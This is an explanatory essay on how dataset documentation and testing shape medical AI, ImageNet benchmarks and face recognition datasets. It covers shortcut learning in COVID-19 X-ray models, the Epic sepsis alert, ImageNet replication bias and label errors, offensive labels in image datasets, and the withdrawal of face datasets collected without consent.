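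Researchers now have better tools for finding shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used models that respond to a single property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a model can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) offers free software that checks a dataset and suggests images for a person to inspect.

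These tools are useful only if developers run them. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) presents another model for telling COVID-19 from other viral pneumonia, which its developers trained on public data and tested at one outside hospital. They acknowledge that they did not check whether it relied on side markers or image borders, a check that is still optional six years after the first papers.

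### What a datasheet would have shown

Honest answers to several of the datasheet's questions would have exposed these flaws. Creators would have had to report the children as a subpopulation under composition, and the different hospitals and years under collection. Under preprocessing, they would have had to say that they cut images out of journal pages.

However, the answers would have to be given separately for each label. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 adults with COVID-19 and 1,000 children without it. The entry "50% adults, 50% children" is true and makes the dataset look balanced. Splitting the entry by diagnosis shows that all the positive cases are adults and all the negative cases are children. The datasheet question about subpopulations covers the dataset as a whole, so a creator could answer it fully without revealing this flaw.

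Combining datasets creates a further difficulty. DeGrave and colleagues say in the final version of their paper that GitHub-COVID clearly documented where its images came from and how they were labelled. The origin of the American archive was also known. Each dataset had a reasonable record, and the problem appeared only when somebody combined them. A combined dataset therefore needs its own datasheet, written by whoever combines the data.

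Missing documentation was not the main reason the best-known X-ray models failed. Anyone who compared the two dataset descriptions could have seen that each diagnosis came from a different source. Requiring developers to report diagnoses by source might still have helped, because it would have made them check. Of the 37 deep-learning papers that Roberts and colleagues examined closely, 26 did not report the demographics of their training and test sets.

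DeGrave and colleagues want developers to routinely report details of patients, hospitals and image processing, partly because statistical methods can use these details to correct for differences between sources. But these corrections fail when all the positive cases come from one source and all the negative cases from another, because making the model ignore the source would also make it ignore the diagnosis.

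### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a runaway reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want to recognise sepsis quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It calculates a score from the patient's record every 15 minutes, and a high score triggers an alert. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (2021), the company built the model from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

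Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital system, and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert setting they examined, the model caught 843 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred and missed the other 1,709. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays altogether.

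These counts give the figure that matters most to a nurse, which is how often an alert is right. It depends on how common sepsis is (2,552 of 38,455 stays, or 6.64%), on the share of sepsis cases that the model catches (843 of 2,552, or 33.0%), and on how often it raises an alert (6,971 of 38,455 stays, or 18.1%):

6.64% × 33.0% ÷ 18.1% = 12.1%.

About one alert in eight was correct, and *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026) also gives a figure of 12%. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays, so a stay with an alert was slightly less than twice as likely to involve sepsis as one picked at random. Staff who see seven false alarms for every real one may stop responding, which clinicians call alert fatigue.

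Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich reports. It said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher threshold would give ordinary doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It added that hospitals should tune the model before using it, and that in real time the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

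The Michigan study counted 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. They are the best argument for the alarm, but there was only one such patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

The point about thresholds is weaker. The study used a threshold within Epic's recommended range, at which the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and a higher threshold would have missed more. No threshold could have raised the AUC above 0.63, because the AUC measures how well the model ranks patients and a threshold only sets the cutoff in that ranking.

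Epic and the Michigan researchers had also defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on the billing codes that hospitals use to charge for treatment. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considers this definition imprecise and of little clinical use. His team combined two definitions, one from public health surveillance and one that required both billing codes and physical signs of sepsis.

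Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that another likely reason for the original model's poor results was its use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. The order predicts sepsis well in old records, but an alert that depends on it warns the doctor of something they already suspect. As with the side marker on an X-ray, the model picks up something staff did rather than the disease.

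Results varied widely at other hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), external tests of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. This makes sense because very ill patients often have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis. The dependence on hospital factors also means that the Michigan result was no better than Epic's for predicting how the model would perform at another hospital.

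### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and a hospital can refit it to its own past patients. Epic put its AUC at 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees for this, which suggests that they had no published document to cite.

The new version of the sepsis model was tested on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had refitted it first. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, so this time the outside results broadly matched the developer's. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, most alerts were still false, but 13% to 26% were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the original version at the same four systems.

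The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, because these scores are unreliable. This left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining 69.9% means the model gave a usable warning for about 42% of all cases.

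Hospitals also needed very different alarm thresholds to catch 60% of the cases in the study, such as a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients than Emory did.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

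### What reading could fix and what needed a test

Good documentation would have addressed several of the problems with Epic's sepsis model. A hospital that knew Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes could have asked how the model performed under a clinical definition. If it also knew that antibiotics were among the predictors, it could have asked how often the alert came before the prescription. Epic had both facts before any hospital turned the alert on. The company says that its customers have "complete transparency" into the model, while the Michigan researchers objected that it was proprietary and hard for outsiders to examine. Both may be right, because a company can show its documentation only to customers.

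A record of the patients would have helped less than one might expect. Suppose that a hospital with a sepsis rate of 2.2%, the rate at MetroHealth, had read the Michigan results and assumed that the original model would catch the same 33% of cases there and raise a false alarm in the same 17% of other stays. The expected share of correct alerts would be

(2.2% × 33%) ÷ (2.2% × 33% + 97.8% × 17%) = 4%.

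In the 2026 test, the original model did better than that at every site, with at least 7% of alerts correct, even though the researchers had set it to catch more cases. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough, but it shows the calculation's weak point. The calculation assumes that a model's error rates stay the same when the patients change, and only a test at the hospital can check that.

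The X-ray models had the same limit. The model trained on Dataset II did worst of all on outside data, even though the dataset's description would have satisfied most readers, since all the images came from one region and one research team had published them. A reader might have guessed that two hospitals print their side markers differently, but not that the markers could change a predicted probability from one in a million to one half.

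Testing, in turn, depends on documentation. Researchers can call a test external only if they have a record of where both sets of patients came from, which the merged X-ray collections lacked. An external test can also miss a shortcut that both datasets share, such as the link between COVID-19 and male patients. Researchers need a record of each patient's sex to find that shortcut.

### How much testing happens now

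An accurate alarm is useful only if patients do better with it. Neither of the two studies that Andrew Wong led on Epic's model measured whether the model reduced deaths. Few other medical AI tools have better evidence. Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and journals for studies of each of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Thirty-four had a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time. Twelve had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had been through a study of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission.

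The search may have missed trials that did not name the device, and nobody would expect a mortality trial for software that only sharpens a scan. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be 30 devices, or about 2%. Lunde blames weak financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and approval routes that let a manufacturer rely on a device's similarity to one already on the market.

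In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict outcomes for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Twenty-seven studies reported external validation, and three reported a prospective evaluation. The reviewers judged 45 to be at high risk of bias.

Studies that test a model on external data can still be poorly reported. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) examined 53 studies of models that predict how ill a COVID-19 patient will become. All of them had included an external test, so they should have been more careful than most. On average, the machine-learning studies fully reported 28.4% of the items on the TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist, and studies using older statistical methods reported 38.1% of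 the items on its predecessor.

The gap between the two groups is hard to interpret, because the checklists differ and TRIPOD+AI appeared only in 2024, after nearly all of these studies. The scoring was also strict, with no credit for an item unless every part was present. But some of the missing facts were so basic that researchers needed no checklist to think of them. For 37 of the 71 models in these studies, the reviewers could not tell how researchers had recruited patients, and for four models they could not tell which country the patients came from.

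## ImageNet: what a benchmark score measures

When a model fails at a new hospital, it is hard to tell which of the many differences between hospitals caused the failure. Researchers in computer vision ran a more controlled experiment by building a second test set for ImageNet, the field's best-known benchmark, following the original published procedure as closely as they could. Every model they tested scored lower on the new images. A year later, another team traced most of the drop to chance variation in the votes used to select images.

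### From a dictionary to a test set

ImageNet began in 2009 as an attempt to illustrate English nouns with photographs. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), co-written by some of ImageNet's makers, describes how they built it. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that a coffee table is a kind of table. They entered each category's names, in several languages, into image search engines. Only about 10% of the results showed the right thing, so the makers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to sort them.

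A worker saw one category, such as "Burmese cat", with its definition, a link to Wikipedia and a collection of candidate pictures. The worker clicked on every picture that contained a Burmese cat, whatever else was in it. A picture went into ImageNet if enough workers chose it, and the number of workers required varied by category.

The full ImageNet dataset has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Most research uses a smaller version with 1,000 categories, made for the annual contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). This version has 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images with public labels, and 100,000 test images with secret labels. Most papers report accuracy on the validation images because anyone can calculate it, so researchers treat them as the test set.

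In 2011 the best entries in the ImageNet contest were wrong about 25% of the time, even with five guesses per image. The AlexNet model cut this to 16% in 2012, according to *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024), and ImageNet scores became a standard measure of progress. By November 2024 other papers had cited the original ImageNet article more than 76,000 times, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024).

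### A second test set

Researchers had spent years testing variations of their models on the same 50,000 images and keeping whichever scored best, so their models might have adapted to those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this with 10,000 new images in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site and source of almost all the original test images, mainly for pictures from the year after ImageNet's collection ended, and found 208,145 candidates. At least ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each candidate in a task that closely copied the original. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it for its category.

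The ImageNet papers do not give the number of votes that each category required, and no publication describes the rule for setting that number in enough detail to apply it again. The team therefore mixed original test images into the workers' tasks, measured how often workers selected each one, and chose new images with similar selection frequencies. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that band. The researchers then reviewed the new images themselves and replaced mistakes and near-duplicates.

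Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44%. When allowed five guesses per image, the best model lost six points, equal to about five years of progress in the contest.

However, the order of the models hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. If models had adapted to the old images, the newest should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from.

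Recht and colleagues therefore suspected the images, and assembled two more test sets from the same candidates:

| How the team chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the selection frequencies of the original images in each category | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Taking images that at least 70% of workers selected | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
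| Taking the ten most-selected images in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three test sets came from the same website, and the researchers had checked the labels in each. Yet accuracy varied by about 14 points between them, a difference as large as the gap between the best and worst neural networks since AlexNet. An ImageNet score of 83% therefore depends partly on how strictly the workers' votes filtered the pictures.

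The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 and the matched set had 0.73, so the matched set should have been slightly easier, but the models were much less accurate on it.

### How noisy votes made the new images harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives the small number of votes per image as the explanation. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would select an image. Some doubtful images get eight votes out of ten by luck, and the more doubtful images the candidate pool contains, the more are accepted this way.

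An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose there are only two kinds of image: clear ones, which 90% of workers would select, and doubtful ones, which 50% would select. The original test set contains only clear images because its makers have already filtered out the doubtful ones. The new candidates, 200 clear and 800 doubtful, come straight from a web search. Ten workers judge each candidate, and the team keeps every image that at least eight of them select.

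- A clear image has a 93% chance of getting eight or more votes, so about 186 of the 200 pass.
- A doubtful image has a 5.5% chance, so about 44 of the 800 pass.

The new test set therefore has about 230 images, of which 19% are doubtful. Readers can't tell from the votes which ones are doubtful, since every image has at least eight. If ten other workers voted, the doubtful images would get five votes each on average.

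Now take a model that is right about 80% of clear images and 40% of doubtful ones. It scores 80% on the original test set. On the new one it scores

0.81 × 80% + 0.19 × 40% = 72.4%.

The score falls by almost eight points, although the model is the same, the team applied a sensible cut-off and no worker made a systematic mistake. The bias arises because the team used a noisy measure to filter a pool full of doubtful images. Collecting 40 votes per image and setting the cut-off at 32 would solve the problem, reducing the expected number of doubtful images in the new test set from 44 to less than one.

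Recht and colleagues matched images by bands of selection frequency instead of using a single cut-off, but luck affects which images are selected within each band in the same way. Engstrom and colleagues collected about 40 new votes per image for the whole matched set and a sample of the original images. Workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time, so the new images were harder despite the matching.

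The team then estimated how models would have scored if workers had found the two sets equally easy to recognise. Adjusting for this with the new votes shrank the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model that also allowed for the noise remaining in even 40 votes reduced it to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The bias therefore explains about 70% of the original fall.

The remainder could have several causes. Some workers click on more pictures than others, whatever the category, and the correction ignores this. The original images had also passed two rounds of voting, years apart, by workers who may have understood the categories differently, while the new images had passed only one. Models may also have adapted somewhat to the old test set. The correction weakens the evidence against this, because it reduces the gain on the new images for each point gained on the old ones from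 1.1 points to 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09. The newest models no longer clearly lost less accuracy than the others, but there is still no sign that they lost more.

### Why the raw votes mattered

Engstrom and colleagues' new votes had an obvious weakness because they came from different workers. The team paid about twice as much per task as the earlier study and accepted only people with a good record on the site. These workers selected the original images 85% of the time, compared with 71% in the earlier study. A sceptic could have said that the two groups of workers just had different opinions about the new images.

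The team could answer this because it had the code and the raw votes from the earlier study. It repeated the matching with only five of the ten votes, which makes the measurement noisier. The fall in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as the explanation predicts. The team also chose images using five votes and checked them against votes it had set aside. The votes used to choose the images overstated the images' selection frequency by two to three points. Both tests used only the original workers' judgements, so a change of workers could not explain the results.

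Recht and colleagues had reported average selection frequencies of 0.71 and 0.73, which is more information than most datasets come with, but these averages made the two sets look well matched. Only someone with the individual votes could split them and see the problem.

It is less clear that better records from ImageNet's makers would have prevented the mistake. Publishing the number of votes required in each category would have left Recht and colleagues with less to guess. But they doubted that the old thresholds would mean the same thing to workers in 2018 as to those in 2010, so they would probably still have had to calibrate their own votes against the original images.

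### Wrong labels in the test set

A vote on a single category shows whether workers accept a label, but a different label may fit better. Recht and colleagues found that workers often confused the category "nail", meaning the metal fastener, with fingernails. A picture may also contain several objects. Workers were told to ignore all but one, so a model can lose a point for correctly naming another.

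Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They flagged examples for which a trained model confidently predicted a different label. For most of the datasets, five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each flagged example, choosing the original label, the predicted one, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the original label, the researchers counted it as an error. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% in QuickDraw (sketches).

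In ImageNet, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the 50,000 test images. For 1,428 of these, most workers agreed that the model's suggested label was right. For the rest, the workers found that both labels applied, found that neither did, or disagreed.

The model may also have missed errors. To check, experts examined 1,000 images that it had not flagged and 934 that it had, spending about 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. They found problems with 16% of the unflagged images, which would bring the total for ImageNet to nearly 20%. That total includes many labels that would be more fairly called incomplete than wrong. In more than half of the problem cases among the unflagged images, both labels fitted, and only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a clearly better label.

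When Northcutt and colleagues corrected wrong labels in the ImageNet test set, the ranking of 34 models on the whole set changed little. But on the 1,428 images with a clear correction, the ranking almost reversed. NASNet, a large model, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that large models are better at learning both the objects and the labellers' habitual mistakes.

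Some of this reversal was inevitable, because a model that matches the original label on one of these images must be wrong by the corrected one. The researchers had also used ResNet-50 to find the errors, so the 1,428 images are ones where its suggestion was better than the original label. This favours ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and perhaps similar models such as ResNet-18.

Label errors can lead developers to choose the worse model, mainly in datasets with more errors than ImageNet. Suppose that model A is right about 80% of correctly labelled images and model B about 78%. On mislabelled images, A gives the true answer 40% of the time and B 60%. If 3% of the labels are wrong, A is better overall, with 78.8% against 77.5%. If 20% are wrong, B is better, with 74.4% against 72%. A developer who has only the faulty labels may still choose A, because repeating a labeller's mistake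 counts as a correct answer. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 when about 9% of the labels are wrong, compared with 2.9% in the images they used.

A datasheet could have warned of ImageNet's labelling errors only if the dataset's creators had measured the error rate, and nobody had looked for these errors. But the creators could have kept and published the annotators' votes for each image, which would have shown later researchers where to look.

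### Labels for people

The problem with ImageNet's labels for people was the categories themselves. The full version of ImageNet had 2,832 categories of people, which held about 8% of its images. The 1,000-category version has only three: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Although the other categories were public for a decade, researchers who used the smaller version had little reason to look at them.

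*Excavating AI*, a 2019 essay by Crawford and Paglen, described the labels in ImageNet's "person" categories. A photograph of a child in sunglasses had the label "failure, loser", and one of a woman asleep on a plane had the label "snob". Other categories were racist or sexist slurs. Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on the "person" categories alone and put it online as *ImageNet Roulette*, where people could upload a photograph of themselves and see the label it assigned.

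ImageNet took its category names from WordNet. When building the dataset, its makers removed any category that WordNet's definition marked as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or a "slur". But WordNet's editors had often left offensive words unmarked, so the filter missed them and ImageNet inherited the gap in WordNet's documentation.

Many inoffensive labels, such as "philanthropist", were also impossible to check from a photograph. Yang and colleagues give three reasons why such categories stayed in ImageNet after workers voted on the pictures. A category stayed if even a few of its pictures passed, which was likely with so many candidates. Workers also tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a given thing, and search engines return the most distinctive pictures. For example, a search for Bahamians returns people in traditional costume, and a stereotype enters the dataset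 when a majority of workers approve these pictures.

To repair ImageNet, Yang and colleagues asked 12 graduate students to flag offensive or sensitive categories, and they flagged 1,593. Online workers then rated how easily they could picture each of the remaining 1,239, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 158 scored 4 or more. Yang and colleagues admit that the ratings were an imperfect test. "Daughter" scored 5, probably because workers could picture their own daughters, but a photograph cannot show that a stranger is somebody's daughter.

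Crawford and Paglen welcomed the first announcement of removals, according to The Art Newspaper (2019), but doubted that this kind of technical correction could resolve the deeper problems. Luccioni and Crawford found that the repaired dataset, released in 2021, still contained 25,593 images from the deleted categories under other labels, because many images had more than one label. They also found pictures of identifiable children and pictures of nudity, and pointed out that nobody in the photographs had consented. The lack of consent is a more serious problem in datasets of faces.

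Few developers used the repaired version. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models in a popular online library, all trained on the full ImageNet or a variant of it. Twenty of the models dated from after the repair, and one used the repaired data. Another 24 used the 2011 version, which the official website no longer offered. Crawford had helped to expose the fault that the repair addressed, but anyone can check this count against the models' descriptions.

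### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

WordNet caused the same problem in 80 Million Tiny Images, which researchers at MIT and New York University introduced in 2006. They gathered the pictures by automatically searching the web for WordNet's nouns, and shrank each one to 32 by 32 pixels. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane's audit, *Large image datasets* (2020), counted 79 million images in the collection and found that the people shown had not agreed to any of them.

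The audit also found slurs among the categories. Nearly 2,000 images were labelled with the N-word, and others had labels such as "child molester", according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adds that the collection contained photographs taken up women's skirts. The creators withdrew the collection within days of a journalist's enquiry, apologised, and asked everyone to delete their copies. In a statement that The Next Web (2020) reproduces, they said they had not known about the labels, which came from the automatic procedure, and that the collection was too large and the pictures too small to check by eye.

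That candid explanation shows that nobody could have written an accurate datasheet for the collection, because its creators could describe their procedure in a sentence but did not know what it had produced. If they had been required to answer the datasheet question about offensive content, they would have had to search at least the category names, which takes far less work than looking at 79 million pictures.

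CIFAR-10, another popular benchmark, drew its images from Tiny Images, and Recht and colleagues used the same collection to build a second test set for it. Accuracy fell there too, by 3 to 15 points. Now that Tiny Images has been withdrawn, researchers can no longer use an official copy to repeat that experiment or fully check the provenance of CIFAR-10, which remained in use. The privacy of the people in the pictures was a good enough reason to accept this loss.

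### Documenting the test itself

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate form for documenting the procedure that turns a model's answers into a score, which datasheets for data and model cards for models were not designed to describe. Its 27 questions cover who made the test and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how the scoring works, and what might make the result unreliable.

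The Meta researchers filled in the form for ImageNet and for two tests of language models. HumanEval runs a model's code to see whether it works, while MT-Bench uses another language model to judge the answers. These tests involve choices that ImageNet's makers never faced. The judging model may have biases, and a model's training data may have included the test questions, which would raise its score without making it more capable. Two tests of "reasoning" may also measure quite different things.

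Three completed examples show that one form can describe very different tests, but they are weak evidence that the form will help anyone choose a better test or read a score more carefully.

The form is also more useful when people fill it in with more detail. For ImageNet, "crowdsourced labels" would correctly describe where the answers came from, but Recht and colleagues needed the number of votes behind each category, and Engstrom and colleagues needed the votes themselves. For language-model benchmarks, the equivalent is the individual ratings that people or judge models give to each answer. Developers could publish these alongside the form with little effort, unless the ratings reveal private information or test questions they want to keep secret.

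## Face datasets: who is missing, who consented and what withdrawal achieves

Nobody asked the people in ImageNet's photographs for permission, and the same is true of most face datasets. The stakes are higher with faces because developers use these datasets to build and test software that identifies people. Critics object to the lack of consent and also complain that some groups hardly appear in the datasets, so nobody notices when the software fails on them. These problems are hard to solve together because the obvious way to add missing faces is to collect more photographs, which can mean including more people without their consent.

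### Who was missing from the test sets

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that labels faces in photographs as male or female. They first examined two existing test sets, IJB-A and Adience, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types from lightest to darkest. People with the three lightest types made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A.

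Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more even test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. About 21% were darker-skinned women. The table gives the share of faces that each company's system got wrong:

| System | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
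|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's overall figure of 12.1% hides an error rate of more than one in three for darker-skinned women. With the mix of people in IJB-A, the overall figure would have hidden even more:

4.4% × 34.7% + 16.0% × 12.0% + 20.2% × 7.1% + 59.4% × 0.3% = 5.1%.

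The system would be just as bad for each group, but its overall error rate would be less than half as high.

Darker-skinned women make up 4.4% of the 500 people in IJB-A, or about 22 women. A datasheet could have included that share but not a reliable error rate for the group, because a mistake about one woman would change the rate by 4.5 percentage points. Measuring the gap in error rates between groups properly therefore required new photographs.

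Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). By then all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. It was higher at two companies that the first study had not tested, 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos. This contrast suggests that public criticism prompted the improvements, though five companies are too few to prove it. The second test also used the same portraits, so the companies may have tuned their systems to them. Because the companies had not disclosed their training data, neither study could establish that a shortage of darker-skinned women in it had caused the errors.

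People can disagree about how unfair a system is even when they have error rates for every group. In the 2018 results, the gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men was about 34 percentage points for both IBM and Face++. But IBM looks far worse by ratio, because its error rate was 116 times as high for the women as for the men, while Face++'s was 43 times as high. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports that researchers at the testing company Fime and their academic partners found no single measure of fairness that reliably detects demographic bias in face recognition. Publishing each group's error rate lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

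### Faces collected without consent

Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to help others develop face recognition. It held about 10 million images of people its makers called celebrities. Researchers and journalists reported in 2019 that many of these people were fairly ordinary citizens, that nobody had asked for their consent, and that companies tied to mass surveillance had used the dataset in published research.

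DukeMTMC, also from 2016, came from video cameras on Duke University's campus. It was a benchmark for software that tracks people from one camera to the next, and its creators named sports, security and surveillance as applications. The people walking past had not consented. The university's institutional review board, which approves research on human subjects, had set conditions for the recording. One of the creators later admitted that the team had broken two of these conditions by filming outdoors instead of indoors and by releasing the data without protections.

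An accurate datasheet for MS-Celeb-1M or DukeMTMC would have disclosed the lack of consent. This might have changed little for MS-Celeb-1M, because researchers routinely took faces from the web, and the uploader of the photographs of autistic children on Kaggle said openly that he had done so. It might have changed more for DukeMTMC, because datasheets include a question about ethical review. Anyone who had to write down the review board's conditions beside a description of the recordings would probably have noticed that the recordings did not meet them.

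The older Labeled Faces in the Wild, or LFW, shows how a dataset's documentation can become outdated when its use changes. Its creators collected the faces from Yahoo News articles and released the dataset in 2007 to measure progress in face recognition. They praised its variety, since earlier collections had mostly come from laboratories. In 2019 a disclaimer on the dataset's website warned that LFW lacked diversity and that nobody should use it to conclude that a system was fit for commercial use. By then companies were selling face recognition, and at least four advertised their scores on LFW.

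Disputes over consent continue. *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026) reports on a lawsuit accusing Meta of extracting biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photographs for a face recognition system.

### What happened after the withdrawals

The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC took both datasets offline in April 2019. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied the effect of these withdrawals in *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*. They listed papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, LFW or their derivatives (modified copies and models trained on the data), then read a sample of 946 and recorded which data each had used.

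Researchers kept using both datasets after they were withdrawn. Among papers published in 2020, the sample contained 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives. The sample covered about a fifth of the papers on each dataset, so the totals would be roughly 365 and 270. Some of those projects must have begun before April 2019, and the researchers involved may not have heard about the withdrawal. But Peng and colleagues could not identify every derivative, so they regard their counts as minimums.

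Most of this use did not involve the original files:

| How papers from 2020 used the data | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| A derived dataset | 72 | 17 |
| A model already trained on the data | 0 | 26 |

Sixty-three of the DukeMTMC uses involved one derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of images of people cropped from the videos. Its makers reused the original labels, which was much cheaper than filming and labelling people from scratch. The people in the cropped images had not consented to being in this dataset either. Other derivatives added new problems. Of the 41 derivatives of the three datasets, seven added new labels, including race, gender and "attractiveness", and 21 made new uses possible, such as recognising people wearing masks.

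Trained models are harder to trace because they contain no recognisable photographs. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The dataset's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but just three of the repositories passed on that restriction. Nine used licences that permit commercial use, and nine had no licence. It was legally unclear whether a dataset's licence also applied to models trained on it. One programmer wrote in an online discussion that nearly everyone assumed it did not, because the alternative would be so inconvenient.

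The withdrawals also made the documentation worse. When Microsoft took down the MS-Celeb-1M website, the licence that forbade redistribution disappeared too, but copies of the images remained on file-sharing sites. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed the dataset "because the research challenge is over". This explanation gave researchers no ethical reason to stop using it. The creator's apology for DukeMTMC appeared in Duke's student newspaper but not on the dataset's website, which stopped working. Unlike the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, neither team asked people to stop using the data.

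### How to announce a withdrawal

Luccioni, Corry and colleagues proposed a standard procedure in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2022). Creators who withdraw a dataset would publish a report that explains:

- why they are withdrawing it and what risks it poses;
- how they will carry out the withdrawal and limit its side effects;
- how people can appeal;
- when the withdrawal takes effect;
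- who, if anyone, may still have access afterwards;
- how journals and conferences should check for further use.

The reports would go into a central archive that also tracks changes to datasets. Researchers may need access to a withdrawn dataset to understand the systems built on it, a concern Crawford and Paglen had raised when they criticised ImageNet. Deleting everything would make such research impossible.

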